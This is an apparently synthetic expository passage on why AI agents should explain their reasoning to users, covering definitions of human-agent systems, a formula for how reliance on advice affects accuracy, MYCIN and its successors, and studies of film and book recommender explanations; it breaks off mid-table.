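# Human-agent systems and why agents need to explain their logic to users

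## What a human-agent system is and what it means for an agent to explain itself

A human-agent system is a person and an artificial agent working on the same task, each able to affect the result. Examples include a clinician reading scans with a program that marks suspicious areas, a driver whose car steers itself on the motorway, and a programmer who gives a bug to a coding agent and reviews the fix. Each person must repeatedly decide whether to follow the agent, correct it or stop it. Since the expert systems of the 1970s, which encoded a specialist's rules, many researchers have held that people cannot decide this well unless they know why the agent did what it did. The field of explainable AI has grown up around providing those reasons. The belief that people need them to decide well is plausible, but some tests have contradicted it.

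### Agents, users and the systems they form

The word "agent" has no settled meaning. Lassiter and Bent, in *Defining AI Agents* (2026), trace the disagreement from the 1970s to the companies that now sell agents. OpenAI defines them as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf". Anthropic's definition is narrower and covers only systems in which a large language model, a program trained on text to produce text, directs its own process and use of tools, so it would exclude a film recommender. The definition in the standard textbook of artificial intelligence, by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, is much broader. As Feng, McDonald and Zhang recall in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025), it counts as an agent anything that perceives its environment through sensors and acts on it through effectors, which includes a thermostat. For questions about explanation, it is useful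 to define an agent between these two extremes, as a program or machine that takes in information and then advises, decides or acts with some independence.

The user is the person who works with the agent. This role is separate from those of the developer who built the agent, the regulator who supervises it and the person its decision affects, though one person can hold several of these roles. Feng and colleagues also count AI systems as users, because agents now send requests to other agents, but the argument about explanation concerns human users.

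*A Call for Collaborative Intelligence* (2025) describes a human-agent system as a framework in which people and agents built on language models interact to accomplish tasks. *LLM-Based Human-Agent Collaboration and Interaction Systems* (2025) adds that the person contributes information the agent lacks, feedback on its output, and control, meaning the power to override, redirect or halt it. A user can type in a delivery address without knowing how the agent works. Correcting the agent is harder because she has to notice that something has gone wrong, and an explanation might help her do that.

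Human-agent systems differ in who makes the final decision and in how much the agent does before a person next steps in.

| System | What the agent does alone | Who makes the final decision |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic tool | Computes a finding or a risk from a patient's data | The clinician |
| Film recommender | Ranks a catalogue and picks the few titles to show | The viewer, among the titles on the screen |
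| Tutoring program | Checks each step, chooses hints and the next problem | The student on the answer, the program on what comes next |
| Chat assistant | Writes an answer or a draft | The person who asked |
| Robot teammate | Moves, searches and reports | The operator or the robot, by prior arrangement |
| Automated car | Steers, brakes and accelerates | The car from moment to moment, unless the driver takes over |
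| Agent for long tasks | Plans and carries out many steps | The agent on most steps, the user at checkpoints and at the end |

The answer to one question does not determine the answer to the other. A viewer makes the final choice of film, but the recommender has already ruled out every title it doesn't show her. A driver may have full authority over an automated car but only two seconds to exercise that authority.

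Engineers have graded the independence of machines for decades. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice from Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale for the remote control of undersea vehicles to the car industry's current levels of driving automation. Feng and colleagues define five levels, named after the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. They illustrate every level with the same agent, the same tools and the same request for help in understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States. An operator does the research while the agent suggests search terms. A collaborator edits the agent's plan and splits the work with it. A consultant answers questions about direction while the agent does the work. The agent contacts an approver only when it needs permission for something risky, and an observer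 can only watch.

Their main point is that the developer chooses how autonomous an agent is, and the agent's ability stays the same along this scale. But how much the user has seen for herself changes. An operator who has read the same reports as the agent can check its summary against her own memory, but an approver who receives a request for permission after an hour of unattended work has little to judge it by except what the agent supplies.

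### The agent's logic and the user's understanding

Rosenfeld and Richardson, in *Explainability in Human-Agent Systems* (2019), define explainability as the human user's ability to understand the agent's logic. By this definition, an agent that gives accurate reasons is not explainable if those reasons don't help its users understand its logic.

Their formal version concerns agents that learn from data. A learning algorithm L works on a set of records R, each holding values for the same features F, and fits them to targets T, the labels it should predict. An interpretation I is a function that takes all of these and returns a representation of L's logic. The explanation E is then

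E = I(L(R × F, T)).

An interpretation can be global, covering everything the model might output, or local, covering one output for one record. Read literally, the equation leaves out the user, although Rosenfeld and Richardson expect two people to understand the same interpretation differently. They use "explicitness" for how easily the intended user can understand what she receives, and they admit that it is hard to measure because it is subjective. Most experimenters use "explanation" in its everyday sense, for the text, chart or list of reasons that the user sees. This usage is more convenient because it treats an explanation as information from or about an agent that is meant to help a person understand an output or action, whether or not it succeeds.

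A small example separates the terms that writers on the subject most often run together. Imagine a bank that scores loan applicants on three features: yearly income and existing debt, both in thousands of euros, and years in the current job. Its model computes

score = income − 2 × debt + 3 × years

and approves anyone with 20 points or more. An applicant with an income of 40, debts of 15 and two years in her job gets 40 − 30 + 6 = 16 points. The loan officer, who is the agent's user, sees a refusal.

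This model is transparent because the officer can read the decision procedure itself. She can also work out that €2,000 less debt would have raised the applicant's score to 20 points. Rosenfeld and Richardson use "transparency" only when the user can understand what she reads and it is the same logic that produced the output.

Suppose the bank replaces the formula with a neural network, whose output depends on thousands of numerical weights acquired in training, and the network refuses the same applicant. Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation matches the process that produced the output, so a printout of the weights would be completely faithful, but it would be useless to the officer. A separate analysis program might vary the applicant's data, measure how the network's output changes, and report that debt was the main factor. The officer can understand this explanation, but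 it may be only partly faithful. If the program's simple account agrees with the network on nine out of ten similar applicants, it misleads her about the tenth.

Or the bank might show her a sentence such as "customers with this profile default three times as often as the average". This is a justification, which is a case for accepting the output and need not describe how the network produced it. The sentence may be true, and a good reason to refuse the loan, even if the network refused it solely because of her two years in the job. Someone can test the difference by lowering the debt in her file and running the network again. If the score does not change at all, the report that debt was the main factor was false. The result does not affect the justification, because the justification made no claim about the network.

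Transparent models can be less accurate. Rosenfeld and Richardson describe an inverse relation between the accuracy of learning methods and how easily people can understand them, with neural networks at one end and small decision trees at the other, though they call this picture somewhat over-simplified. A decision tree with hundreds of branches, for example, is too large for people to follow even though its logic is fully visible. Some researchers have also built models that add up a separate curve for each feature. These are more accurate than a plain formula and still show each feature's contribution.

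Rosenfeld and Richardson draw on three older theories to address what an explanation should contain. Roger Schank holds that people want an explanation when something doesn't fit their internal picture of the world. A user's picture of how the agent behaves is called a mental model. For Bas van Fraassen, an explanation answers a question of the form "why this and not that?". Peter Achinstein treats explaining as communication, so a good explanation supplies what the recipient asked for and may leave out the rest.

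Different people need different explanations of the bank's original formula. The applicant wants to know why she was refused rather than approved, so she needs to hear that she has €2,000 too much debt. An officer who approved a similar customer last week needs to know how the two cases differ. An auditor wants the formula itself. All three answers are faithful, but none would serve the other two people well. The earliest programs that explained themselves, including the medical adviser MYCIN, mostly offered a reasoning trace, the step-by-step record an agent produces as it works toward its output. Rosenfeld and Richardson consider these raw traces better suited to debugging than to other uses, because understanding them takes the designer's technical knowledge.

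### Six reasons to explain and three levels of need

Rosenfeld and Richardson collect six reasons from earlier work for making an agent explain itself. Explanations give users control, because a user who sees the reasons for a decision can choose whether to accept it. They may also help her confirm that a choice is safe, for herself or for a patient. They may build trust, especially when she suspects a mistake or has little experience with the agent. They may show whether a decision is fair, ethical and legal. Scientists may use them for discovery, for example to learn about a disease from a diagnostic program that doctors already trust as a black box. Developers need them for debugging, because they cannot test an agent in every situation it will meet. In discussing trust, Rosenfeld and Richardson cite Ribeiro and colleagues, who found text classifiers that scored well by relying on documents'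 headings rather than their content, a fault that the accuracy figures alone would not have revealed.

Some of these purposes conflict. Control requires information that would let the user reject a bad decision, while trust, where it amounts to acceptance, requires information that keeps her from rejecting it. The wording of the control reason blurs the two because it refers to an agent that justifies its decisions, and a justification, as the authors define it, need not have any connection with how the agent decided. They do distinguish kinds of trust. They think an approximate explanation can foster trust based on predictability, but they argue that a deeper trust, based on understanding the other party's intentions, requires transparency.

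The last three reasons mostly serve people other than the everyday user, and the law extends the duty to explain to people who never use the agent. Article 15 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's data protection law, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" when a fully automated decision seriously affects them. The Court of Justice of the European Union read this as "a genuine right to an explanation" in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), where a mobile operator had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit assessment. The court held that giving her a complex formula would not satisfy the duty, but that telling her how far the result would have changed with different data might, as with the €2,000 of debt in the bank example. The regulation is under revision. Rudl reported in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*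 (2026) that EU governments agreed their negotiating position in October 2026 and that the European Parliament should settle its own in February.

Not every system needs to explain itself, and Rosenfeld and Richardson distinguish three levels of need: not helpful, beneficial and critical. In their account, the level depends on how the person and the agent share control. A robot under full remote control is an extension of its operator, so it doesn't need to explain itself to them. An agent with full control doesn't need to either, they argue, particularly if its reasons are obvious, as when a recommender uses a well-known method. Explanations are also unnecessary where a bad result would do little harm or where everyone already accepts the agent's decisions.

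On this account, explanations are critical when the agent exists to support a human task. A tutoring program has to give reasons for its guidance because guidance is what it provides. Programs that support decisions in medicine or search and rescue leave the final decision to a person, who needs some basis for making it. Explanations are also critical if people would refuse to use the system without them. The middle level covers systems that perform at their best without explanations, though explanations still help, for instance by reassuring a new user.

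Most of the support for these claims comes from what the systems are for. The claims could also be tested by comparing users who receive explanations with users who don't. If the need in decision support is critical, people who receive only advice should do clearly worse than people who also receive reasons. If explanations do not help with a recommender, removing them should leave users no worse off. The claim about full control looks the most open to challenge, because it holds only if the user has no decision left to make. A person who delegates a day's work to an agent must still decide whether to accept the result, after watching almost none of the work.

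Rosenfeld and Richardson also propose a way to score a whole system. They list its goals, such as accuracy, fairness and the user's performance, then give each goal an importance and a grade between 0 and 1, with the importances adding up to 1. They multiply each goal's importance by its grade, then multiply the results together to get the system's utility. A grade of zero on any goal makes the utility zero, which suits hard requirements such as fairness. For a fixed list of goals, however, the importances multiply into one constant, so changing them doesn't affect how systems rank. Rosenfeld and Richardson also concede that there is no accepted scale for grading faithfulness or explicitness. A simpler measure is enough for tasks that have a right answer.

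### How advice turns into accuracy

Suppose an agent gives the right answer in a share p of cases, and a user sees its answer and makes the final decision. Let a be the share of the agent's right answers that she adopts. Let r, the error recovery rate, be the share of the agent's wrong answers for which she ends with the right answer. Cohen, Feng and colleagues measure both a and r in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026). They count a recovery only if the user rejects the wrong answer and also finds the correct one. Rejecting it is enough when there are only two options, but with five she can still pick another wrong answer.

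The user can end up right in only two ways. Either the agent is right and she follows it, which happens in p × a of all cases, or the agent is wrong and she corrects it, which happens in (1 − p) × r. The two cannot occur together, so they add:

accuracy = p × a + (1 − p) × r.

*AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025) reaches the same sum for yes-or-no decisions, as correct adherence plus correct overriding. It separates reliance, the behaviour of following the agent's advice or leaving a decision to it, from trust, which is an attitude. A user in a hurry may follow advice she does not trust. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) describes the two ways reliance can fail. Overreliance means following the agent when it is wrong, which lowers r, and underreliance means rejecting the agent when it is right, which lowers a. Calibrated reliance means following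 right advice and overriding wrong advice. If a user always did this, and always found the correct alternative, both a and r would be 1.

Take an agent that is right 80% of the time, and a user who adopts 90% of its right answers and recovers from 30% of its wrong ones. The formula gives

0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.72 + 0.06 = 0.78.

The pair does worse than the agent alone. In a hundred cases the agent is right 80 times, and the user throws away 8 of those answers. It is wrong 20 times, and she rescues 6. To break even she would have to rescue 8 of the 20, an error recovery rate of 0.4, and the pair beats the agent only if r is higher than that. In general, the condition is

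r > p × (1 − a) / (1 − p).

If the decisions are yes or no, the user in the example overrides wrong advice three times as often as right advice (30% against 10%), so she can tell the two apart to some extent. But right advice is four times as common as wrong advice, so she still does worse than the agent alone. Someone who could not tell them apart, and overrode a random tenth of the answers, would score 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. Schoeffer and colleagues prove that on yes-or-no decisions, with an agent that does better than chance, a person who cannot distinguish right from wrong advice can never be expected to beat the agent, and can match it only by always following its advice.

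The condition becomes harder to meet as agents improve. At p = 0.95 and a = 0.9, r would have to be 1.9, which is impossible because r cannot exceed 1. A user who rejects one right answer in ten cannot improve on any agent that is right more than about 91% of the time, even if she catches every error. Overriding the agent too often also rules out improvement. An agent with 80% accuracy is wrong in only 20 cases out of 100, so a user who overrides it more than 40 times must be overriding more right answers than wrong ones. In the terms of Schoeffer and colleagues, she must follow at least 60% of its advice to have any chance of improving on its accuracy.

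A human-agent pair that scores below its agent alone may still be worth having. If the user would have scored 0.65 alone, then 0.78 is a large gain for her, and there may be legal or moral reasons for a person to make the decision anyway. The formula also counts all errors equally, although a missed tumour and a false alarm have different consequences, and it is of little use for decisions with no correct answer, such as which film to watch.

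An explanation shown beside an answer cannot change p, because the agent has already produced the answer. (A developer who learns from explanations can raise the p of the next version, which is the debugging reason.) An explanation can therefore improve the user's accuracy only by raising a or r, that is, by making her readier to adopt right answers or better at recovering from wrong ones. If it raises one and lowers the other, the changes in a and r are weighted by p and 1 − p. When p is 0.8, a gain of one percentage point in a offsets a loss of four in r. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) reports an example of this imbalance. Across ten datasets on which the AI was right 77% of the time, the study compared people who received AI advice with an arrangement in which an independent person broke the tie whenever a human and the AI disagreed. The tiebreakers rejected fewer of the AI's errors but still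 produced more accurate decisions, because they more often confirmed the AI when it was right.

So two explanations can both raise accuracy but have opposite effects on the user. One that leaves a at 0.9 and raises r from 0.3 to 0.5 brings the pair's accuracy to 0.82, above the agent's own, because the user catches more of the agent's mistakes. Another might be so persuasive that she accepts everything, which raises a to 1, lowers r to 0 and brings the pair's accuracy to 0.80, two points above the original 0.78. If a study reported only accuracy, the second explanation would look like a success, even though the user no longer corrects anything and the agent would have done equally well without her.

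## MYCIN, a medical adviser built to answer "why" and "how"

MYCIN was a program that advised physicians on which antibiotics to give a patient with a severe infection. This decision is difficult because treatment often has to start before the laboratory has identified the organism. Researchers at Stanford University began work on MYCIN in 1972. It first covered blood infections and later meningitis, an infection of the membranes around the brain. *The Structure of the MYCIN System* (1978) divides the program into three parts, which run the consultation, explain it, and let specialists add to the program's medical knowledge. The designers planned the explanation part from the start because they thought physicians would more readily accept advice that the program could explain.

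### Rules, goals and certainty factors

MYCIN stored its medical knowledge as several hundred if-then rules, which the programmers wrote with specialists in infectious disease. Rule 37, for example, applies to a bacterium that is gram-negative (a standard dye test leaves it pink rather than violet), rod-shaped, and able to grow with or without oxygen. If the patient did not catch it in hospital, MYCIN concludes that it belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae, a family that includes *E. coli*. The conclusion has a certainty factor of 0.8, a measure of how strongly to believe it if all the conditions definitely hold.

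The program used backward chaining, starting from a goal and looking for rules whose conclusions would settle it. To choose a drug, it had to identify the organism. Rule 3 could help with that, but only once the organism's category was known. Rule 37 could supply the category, but one of its conditions was whether the patient had caught the infection in hospital. No rule could determine this, so MYCIN asked the physician.

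When several rules supported the same conclusion, MYCIN combined their certainty factors. For two positive factors x and y, the result is

x + y × (1 − x).

If one rule supports *E. coli* with a certainty of 0.6 and another with 0.5, the combined certainty is 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.8. The second rule removes half of the doubt left by the first, so more evidence raises the total but never takes it past 1. *Methods for Generating Explanations* (Scott, Clancey and colleagues, 1977) reproduces a consultation in which three rules raised the certainty of *E. coli* to 0.47, then 0.55 and finally 0.74.

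### Asking WHY and HOW

Another of their examples shows the explanation commands in use. The physician has answered 14 questions, and question 15 is whether the patient caught the infection in hospital. Instead of answering, she types WHY. MYCIN prints the goal her answer would serve, which is to determine the organism's category. It then prints Rule 37, separating the three conditions already established from the one still open. She can see that a "no" would strongly suggest the Enterobacteriaceae.

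She types WHY again, and MYCIN explains the goal one level up, which is to determine the organism's identity. Rule 3 uses the category to do this. By repeating the command, she could reach the top goal, choosing a treatment.

HOW traces a conclusion back to the rules and answers behind it. Every condition on the screen has a number, and the user types HOW with the number of the statement that the organism grows with or without oxygen. MYCIN prints Rule 27, which gave that conclusion a certainty of 0.8 and gave 0.2 to the alternative that the organism grows only without oxygen. When she asks how the program established that the organism was gram-negative, it replies "You said so" and gives the number of the question she had answered, which would let her notice if she had mistyped that laboratory result.

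The physician could also type questions in ordinary English, such as why MYCIN had ruled out streptococcus. The program matched each question against about 50 sentence patterns and a dictionary of about 1,400 terms. To explain why it had not reached a conclusion, it reported what had stopped the relevant rules from applying.

MYCIN drew all these answers from its rules and from a record it kept as it ran. This record, called the history tree, listed each goal, the rules tried for it, and whether each rule succeeded or why it failed. WHY looked up the rule that had raised the current goal, and HOW looked up the rules or the answer that had settled an earlier goal. The programmers had built every rule from 60 basic functions, each with an English template, so the program could translate any rule into English automatically. The physician therefore read a translation of the same rule that the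 computer executed, and when a specialist changed a rule, its explanation changed too.

This ensured that MYCIN's explanations matched its actual reasoning, which nobody can assume of the reasoning that a chat assistant writes out. The one exception was that the explanation routines did not read the code that decided which rule to try and when. Programmers had written their own understanding of that code into the routines, so a later change to the code could have made some answers false until someone updated the routines.

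### Good advice that physicians did not use

Yu, Fagan and colleagues tested MYCIN on meningitis in *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (1979). A physician who did not know MYCIN's methods chose ten difficult cases from a county hospital's records. Five infectious disease specialists on the Stanford faculty, a research fellow, a resident and a medical student each prescribed treatment for every case, using the same written summaries that the researchers used to run MYCIN. With MYCIN's prescription and the treatment the patient had actually received, each case had ten prescriptions. Eight specialists from other institutions then judged them all, in random order and a uniform format, without knowing that one prescriber was a computer program.

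| Prescriber | "Acceptable" ratings, out of 80 | Cases in which most evaluators approved, out of 10 | Cases in which the drugs missed a treatable organism |
|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 52 (65%) | 7 | 0 |
| Highest-rated faculty specialist | 50 (62.5%) | 5 | 1 |
| Research fellow | 48 (60%) | 5 | 1 |
| The patients' own physicians | 46 (57.5%) | 7 | 0 |
| Resident | 36 (45%) | 3 | 1 |
| Lowest-rated faculty specialist | 34 (42.5%) | 3 | 0 |
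| Medical student | 24 (30%) | 1 | 3 |

The five faculty specialists averaged 55.5%. MYCIN's lead over the best of them was two ratings out of 80, on only ten cases, so the result places the program at the specialists' level but doesn't establish that it was better. The low scores for both MYCIN and the specialists reflect how much experts disagree. In one case, MYCIN and four of the evaluators prescribed penicillin alone, and the other four evaluators marked that choice unacceptable because they would have added a second drug.

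Yu and colleagues measured something close to the accuracy formula's p, the quality of the agent's own answers. The evaluators saw prescriptions without explanations, and no physician treated anyone on MYCIN's advice. The study therefore left untested whether WHY and HOW helped users accept good advice or catch bad advice.

Two years later, Teach and Shortliffe (1981), in *An Analysis of Physicians' Attitudes*, asked 146 physicians what they wanted from such programs. Shortliffe had written the original MYCIN for his doctoral thesis. Of the 146, 85 had signed up for a Stanford course on medical computing. The other 61 came from the medical school and nearby practices, where 41% of the 149 physicians contacted replied. The physicians in the sample rated 15 possible demands from −2 to +2. The ability to explain decisions ranked first, with a mean of 1.42, followed by being portable and available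 at any time and place, with 1.14. Never making a wrong diagnosis scored −0.45, and only setting the standard for acceptable practice scored lower.

Teach and Shortliffe concluded that physicians would reject a program that gave dogmatic advice, however accurate. Their survey offers limited support for this. Respondents rated each demand separately, so they never had to choose between a better explanation and a better diagnosis, and they were imagining a program rather than using one. Teach and Shortliffe's recommendation that a system justify its advice in "understandable and persuasive" terms is also ambiguous, because a persuasive case for a wrong prescription makes the error harder to catch.

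MYCIN never entered routine use. A lack of explanations can hardly have been the main reason, since it had the feature that the physicians in the survey ranked first. It did much worse on the second demand. The physician had to type the patient's history and laboratory results into a terminal, and in one published consultation MYCIN was still trying to identify the organism at question 42. *Annotated Typescript of a Sample MYCIN Consultation* reproduces a session from June 1978 that opens with instructions on which keys delete a character, a word or a line. Yu and colleagues also listed costs and legal implications as unanswered questions. Teach and Shortliffe first recommended disturbing existing practice as little as possible, ideally by replacing something the physician already did, but MYCIN added a long task to the physician's day. Better explanations might have made the extra time seem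 worthwhile, but neither study compared physicians who had them with physicians who did not.

### The rule about tetracycline

Scott and colleagues had held that printing a rule would serve as an explanation, provided that the rule's content "adequately shows why an action was taken". William Clancey, one of the group, found that the content often did not show this. He had joined the project in 1975 and was soon puzzled by a rule against prescribing the antibiotic tetracycline to patients under eight. He recalled in *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"* (1993) that he understood every word of the rule but could not see why it was correct.

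The reason is that tetracycline binds to calcium in growing bones and teeth and can permanently discolour the teeth. Clancey (1983), in *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, pointed out that MYCIN contained none of this information. It could truthfully cite the rule as its reason for avoiding the drug, but it could not tell a physician the reason for the rule itself.

The omission matters most when the rule should not apply. If a child has a life-threatening infection and needs tetracycline, stained teeth are acceptable, and a physician who knows the reason for the rule can deliberately break it. She can't judge this from the printed rule, because it would read the same if tetracycline stopped children's hearts. To override an agent well, she needs to know what harm its rules are meant to prevent.

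Clancey found other reasons missing from the trace. MYCIN established that a patient had meningitis before it asked whether the meningitis was bacterial, a sensible strategy because it narrows a broad diagnosis step by step. But the rule writers had expressed this strategy only through the order of the conditions, so the program could not report it. Other sequences had no medical reason. MYCIN tried the rules for a goal in numerical order, so it might ask about alcoholism before steroids only because someone had entered the alcoholism rule first.

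An accurate printout of a rule could still suggest the wrong reason for it. One rule concluded that certain bacteria might be causing meningitis if, among other things, the patient was over 17 and an alcoholic. The age condition was there only to keep MYCIN from asking the physician whether a child was an alcoholic, but a reader would naturally take it, like the alcoholism, as evidence about the bacteria. The certainty factors were also ambiguous. According to Clancey, they generally combined the likelihood of a disease with the importance of considering it when choosing a treatment, so the physician could not tell from the number alone whether an organism was probable or merely too dangerous to ignore.

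When Clancey's group asked physicians to justify rules that they believed and followed, the physicians often could not, or answered so slowly and tentatively that they were clearly not reciting steps they normally took. So the reasons were not missing from the program simply because someone forgot to enter them. An expert who knows not to give a child tetracycline doesn't work through the chemistry each time, and a complete and truthful record of her thinking would also omit it. A true trace can therefore fail to explain an output, because it contains the steps that produced the output but not necessarily the reasons for trusting those steps.

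A system that gives reasons has to stop somewhere, because the account of tetracycline can continue down to the theory of chemical bonds. Clancey argued that an explanation satisfies people once it reaches something they already understand, such as the fact that nobody wants black teeth. An explanation can also be useful without being accurate. Medical students remembered that a low glucose level in the spinal fluid suggests bacterial meningitis by picturing bacteria eating the glucose, even though research had discredited that account.

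### NEOMYCIN and XPLAIN

Clancey made his discoveries while trying to teach students with MYCIN's rules, and his group rebuilt the program for teaching. The new version, which Clancey and Letsinger introduced in *NEOMYCIN*, separated the diagnostic strategy from the medical facts. *Strategic Explanations for a Diagnostic Consultation System* (Hasling, Clancey and Rennels, 1983) describes that strategy as 30 tasks, such as testing a hypothesis, and 74 "metarules" for carrying them out, none of which mentions medicine. When a physician asked why NEOMYCIN was asking whether a patient had recently been in hospital, it replied that it was rounding out the diagnostic information with a general look at her medical history, whereas MYCIN would have printed a rule about particular bacteria.

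NEOMYCIN's answers were still traces of the program's reasoning. Its tasks and metarules directed the consultation, so it could report its strategy as faithfully as MYCIN had reported its rules. Like MYCIN, however, it could not justify the rules it followed, and Hasling and colleagues left the justification of its metarules for future work. Their trials also showed that users needed to understand the medical concepts before they could appreciate an explanation of the strategy.

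William Swartout tried to supply the missing medical reasons. His test case was a program that advised on doses of digitalis, a heart drug with a small margin between a helpful dose and a poisonous one. A high level of calcium in the blood makes the drug more dangerous. When a user asked the original program why it needed the calcium level, it replied that it was beginning therapy, that this involved checking sensitivities, and that it was now checking the sensitivity due to calcium. *XPLAIN* (Swartout, 1983) compares such a program to a cook who can bake a good cake from a recipe but can't explain why the recipe works, because the cook doesn't know what the baking powder is for.

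The person who wrote a program usually knew the reasons for its steps, so Swartout set out to record that reasoning as the program was written. In his system, XPLAIN, one program writes the medical adviser and records its reasoning. It starts from the goal of administering digitalis and breaks this into smaller steps using two bodies of knowledge. One is a model of causes, which includes the fact that digitalis and high calcium both make other parts of the heart more likely to take over from its natural pacemaker, which can lead to a fatal rhythm. The other is a set of general treatment principles. One principle is that if a finding adds to a dangerous effect of a drug, patients with that finding should get less of the drug. XPLAIN matches this principle to the model, finds that high calcium fits, and writes a step that checks calcium and lowers the dose if it is high.

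A user who asks the new adviser about calcium therefore learns that the program reduces the dose because high calcium has the same effect on the heart as digitalis. The adviser could calculate the dose without that fact, so the answer goes beyond a trace of the calculation. It is still faithful to the program, because that fact is the reason the program includes the calcium check. A justification added afterwards could stop matching the code.

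The method works only where somebody can supply the causes. Textbooks supplied them for digitalis, but many of MYCIN's rules rested on complications that medicine understood poorly. Swartout also had no solution for one kind of question that users asked. In 1979 he had medical students and fellows run the older digitalis program and ask him their questions aloud. Some asked how it calculated a figure and others why it recommended a step, and XPLAIN could handle both. But one user, when asked whether the patient's kidney function was stable, wondered whether "stable" included function that was abnormal but not changing. To resolve that confusion, a program would have to represent both what the user thought the word meant and what its designers meant by it.

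By 1993 Clancey saw explanation as something the program and the user work out together, and he regretted having treated it as a transfer of knowledge from an expert program to an ignorant user. He wrote that if he could start again, he would give medical students MYCIN along with cases that showed what it could do, then challenge them to find patients in the clinic on whom it failed and to explain why.

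## Film recommendations and the reasons shown with them

MYCIN could give reasons for its advice because specialists had written their knowledge down as rules. Many film recommenders have no such rules. They use collaborative filtering, which uses other people's ratings to predict whether a viewer will like a film and needs no information about plot, cast or genre. Their designers must therefore choose what to show as the reason for a recommendation, and some of the options have little to do with how the prediction was made.

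### One prediction, several explanations

Suppose a viewer has not seen a certain film. The recommender compares her past ratings with those of other users, on films they have both rated, and gives each user a similarity score, here from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (perfect agreement). It then finds the most similar users who have rated the film, called her neighbours. Three neighbours, with similarities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, gave it 5, 4 and 2 stars out of 5. The recommender multiplies each rating by the similarity, adds the results and divides by the sum of the similarities:

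(0.9 × 5 + 0.6 × 4 + 0.3 × 2) / (0.9 + 0.6 + 0.3) = 7.5 / 1.8 ≈ 4.2.

A plain average would be 3.7, but the prediction is higher because the neighbour most like her loved the film. The recommender repeats this for every film she hasn't seen and puts the highest predictions at the top of her list. Working systems use more neighbours and correct for people who rate everything generously.

A table of the three ratings and similarities would be completely faithful, since she could redo the calculation herself. A bar chart of her neighbours' ratings is less faithful because, although the ratings are real, she can't get from a 5, a 4 and a 2 to 4.2 without the similarities.

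The explanation "Because you watched *Alien*" may be true or false. Her rating of *Alien* affects the prediction only by making some users count as more similar to her than others. We can apply the test for the bank's neural network here by deleting that rating and recalculating the prediction. If the similarities change to 0.5, 0.6 and 0.6, the prediction drops to 3.6 and *Alien* did matter, but if the prediction stays at 4.2, it did not.

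The service could also tell her that its past predictions for her were right 80% of the time. This figure helps her decide how much to rely on the service, but it is a justification and would be the same for any film on the list. "Stars your favourite actor" is also a justification, because the calculation didn't use the cast, but it may still be useful. Tintarev and Masthoff, in *Evaluating the effectiveness of explanations for recommender systems*, point out that "It is a funny comedy" can help someone choose even when the recommendation came from other users' ratings.

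Netflix tells its members that it estimates how much they will enjoy a title using information that includes their viewing history, their ratings, and members with similar tastes. Modern recommenders often learn large sets of unnamed numerical factors, which makes their predictions much harder to explain than a simple sum. One workaround is to run a simple recommender alongside the complex one and show the simple one's reason whenever both pick the same film. The viewer then sees an accurate explanation of the simple recommender's calculation, even though the complex one chose the film.

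### Twenty-one displays on MovieLens

Herlocker, Konstan and Riedl (2000), in *Explaining Collaborative Filtering Recommendations*, tested 21 ways of presenting a film recommendation on 78 users of MovieLens, a recommendation site run by researchers at the University of Minnesota. They asked each participant to imagine having a free evening and seven dollars for a cinema ticket, then showed them 21 recommendations, each presented in a different way. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how likely they would be to go and see each film. For comparison, two of the 21 presentations gave no reason for the recommendation.

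| Display | Relation to the calculation | Mean score |
|---|---|---|
| Chart of neighbours' ratings, grouped into good, neutral and bad | Real ratings, no similarities | 5.25 |
| The system's past accuracy for this user | None | 5.19 |
| Favourite actor or actress | None | 4.92 |
| Detailed description of the process | Describes the method in general | 4.64 |
| No reason (two versions) | None | 4.53 and 4.51 |
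| Graph of neighbours' ratings and similarities | Shows the main inputs | 4.36 |
| Number of neighbours and their average similarity | Real figures, no ratings | 4.08 |
| Average rating from all users | A different calculation | 3.94 |

Explanations that reflected the system's calculation more faithfully did not consistently score higher. The graph that came closest to showing the whole calculation did slightly worse than giving no reason, while the system's track record, which has no bearing on the particular film, came second. People seem to have preferred what they could take in at a glance. They also differed a good deal over the favourite actor, and Tintarev and Masthoff suggest this mattered much more to some than to others.

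A high score meant only that a display made people want to see the film. Herlocker and colleagues ran a field study with 210 MovieLens users to find out whether explanations improved their choices. They gave explanations to some users and asked every user to report on the films they went to see. They could neither prove nor disprove that explanations led to better choices. Still, 86% of the users who answered a closing survey wanted explanations added to the site.

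### Ratings before and after

There is no correct film to score a user's choice against, so Bilgic and Mooney (2005), in *Explaining Recommendations*, judged explanations by the user's own later opinion. If an explanation informs her well, her opinion of the item after reading it should be close to her opinion after trying the item. If her opinion drops, the explanation oversold the item.

They tested this with 34 people and a book recommender called LIBRA. Each participant rated a recommended book from 1 to 5 based only on the explanation, without seeing the book's title or author, then looked at its Amazon page as a substitute for reading it and rated it again.

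The second ratings averaged 3.75. Participants' first ratings averaged 4.49 when they saw a grouped chart of neighbours' ratings, the type that had come first on MovieLens, so the chart led them to overrate the books by about three quarters of a point. With two other explanations, the first ratings also averaged 3.75. One listed keywords from the book's description that had counted in its favour. The other listed the participant's earlier-rated books that had most influenced the recommendation, much like "because you watched".

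An average error of zero can hide large mistakes, since overrating one book by two points and underrating another by two cancel out. Bilgic and Mooney therefore also measured the correlation between the first and second ratings, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no relation. It was 0.34 for the keywords and 0.23 for the influential books, so both helped a little. For the chart it was −0.02, which means participants who had seen it could not tell which books they would like.

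The chart failed even though its ratings were real. A recommender picks items that the neighbours liked, so the "good" bar will be tall for almost everything it recommends. A chart that looks much the same for every item can't help users choose between them. The second ratings were based on Amazon pages, and reading one is a poor substitute for reading the book. If its reviews lean towards praise, they would have raised the second ratings and made the overselling look smaller than it was.

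### Seven aims that can conflict

Tintarev and Masthoff list seven aims that an explanation can serve in a recommender.

| Aim | What success would look like |
|---|---|
| Transparency | The viewer understands how the system picks films |
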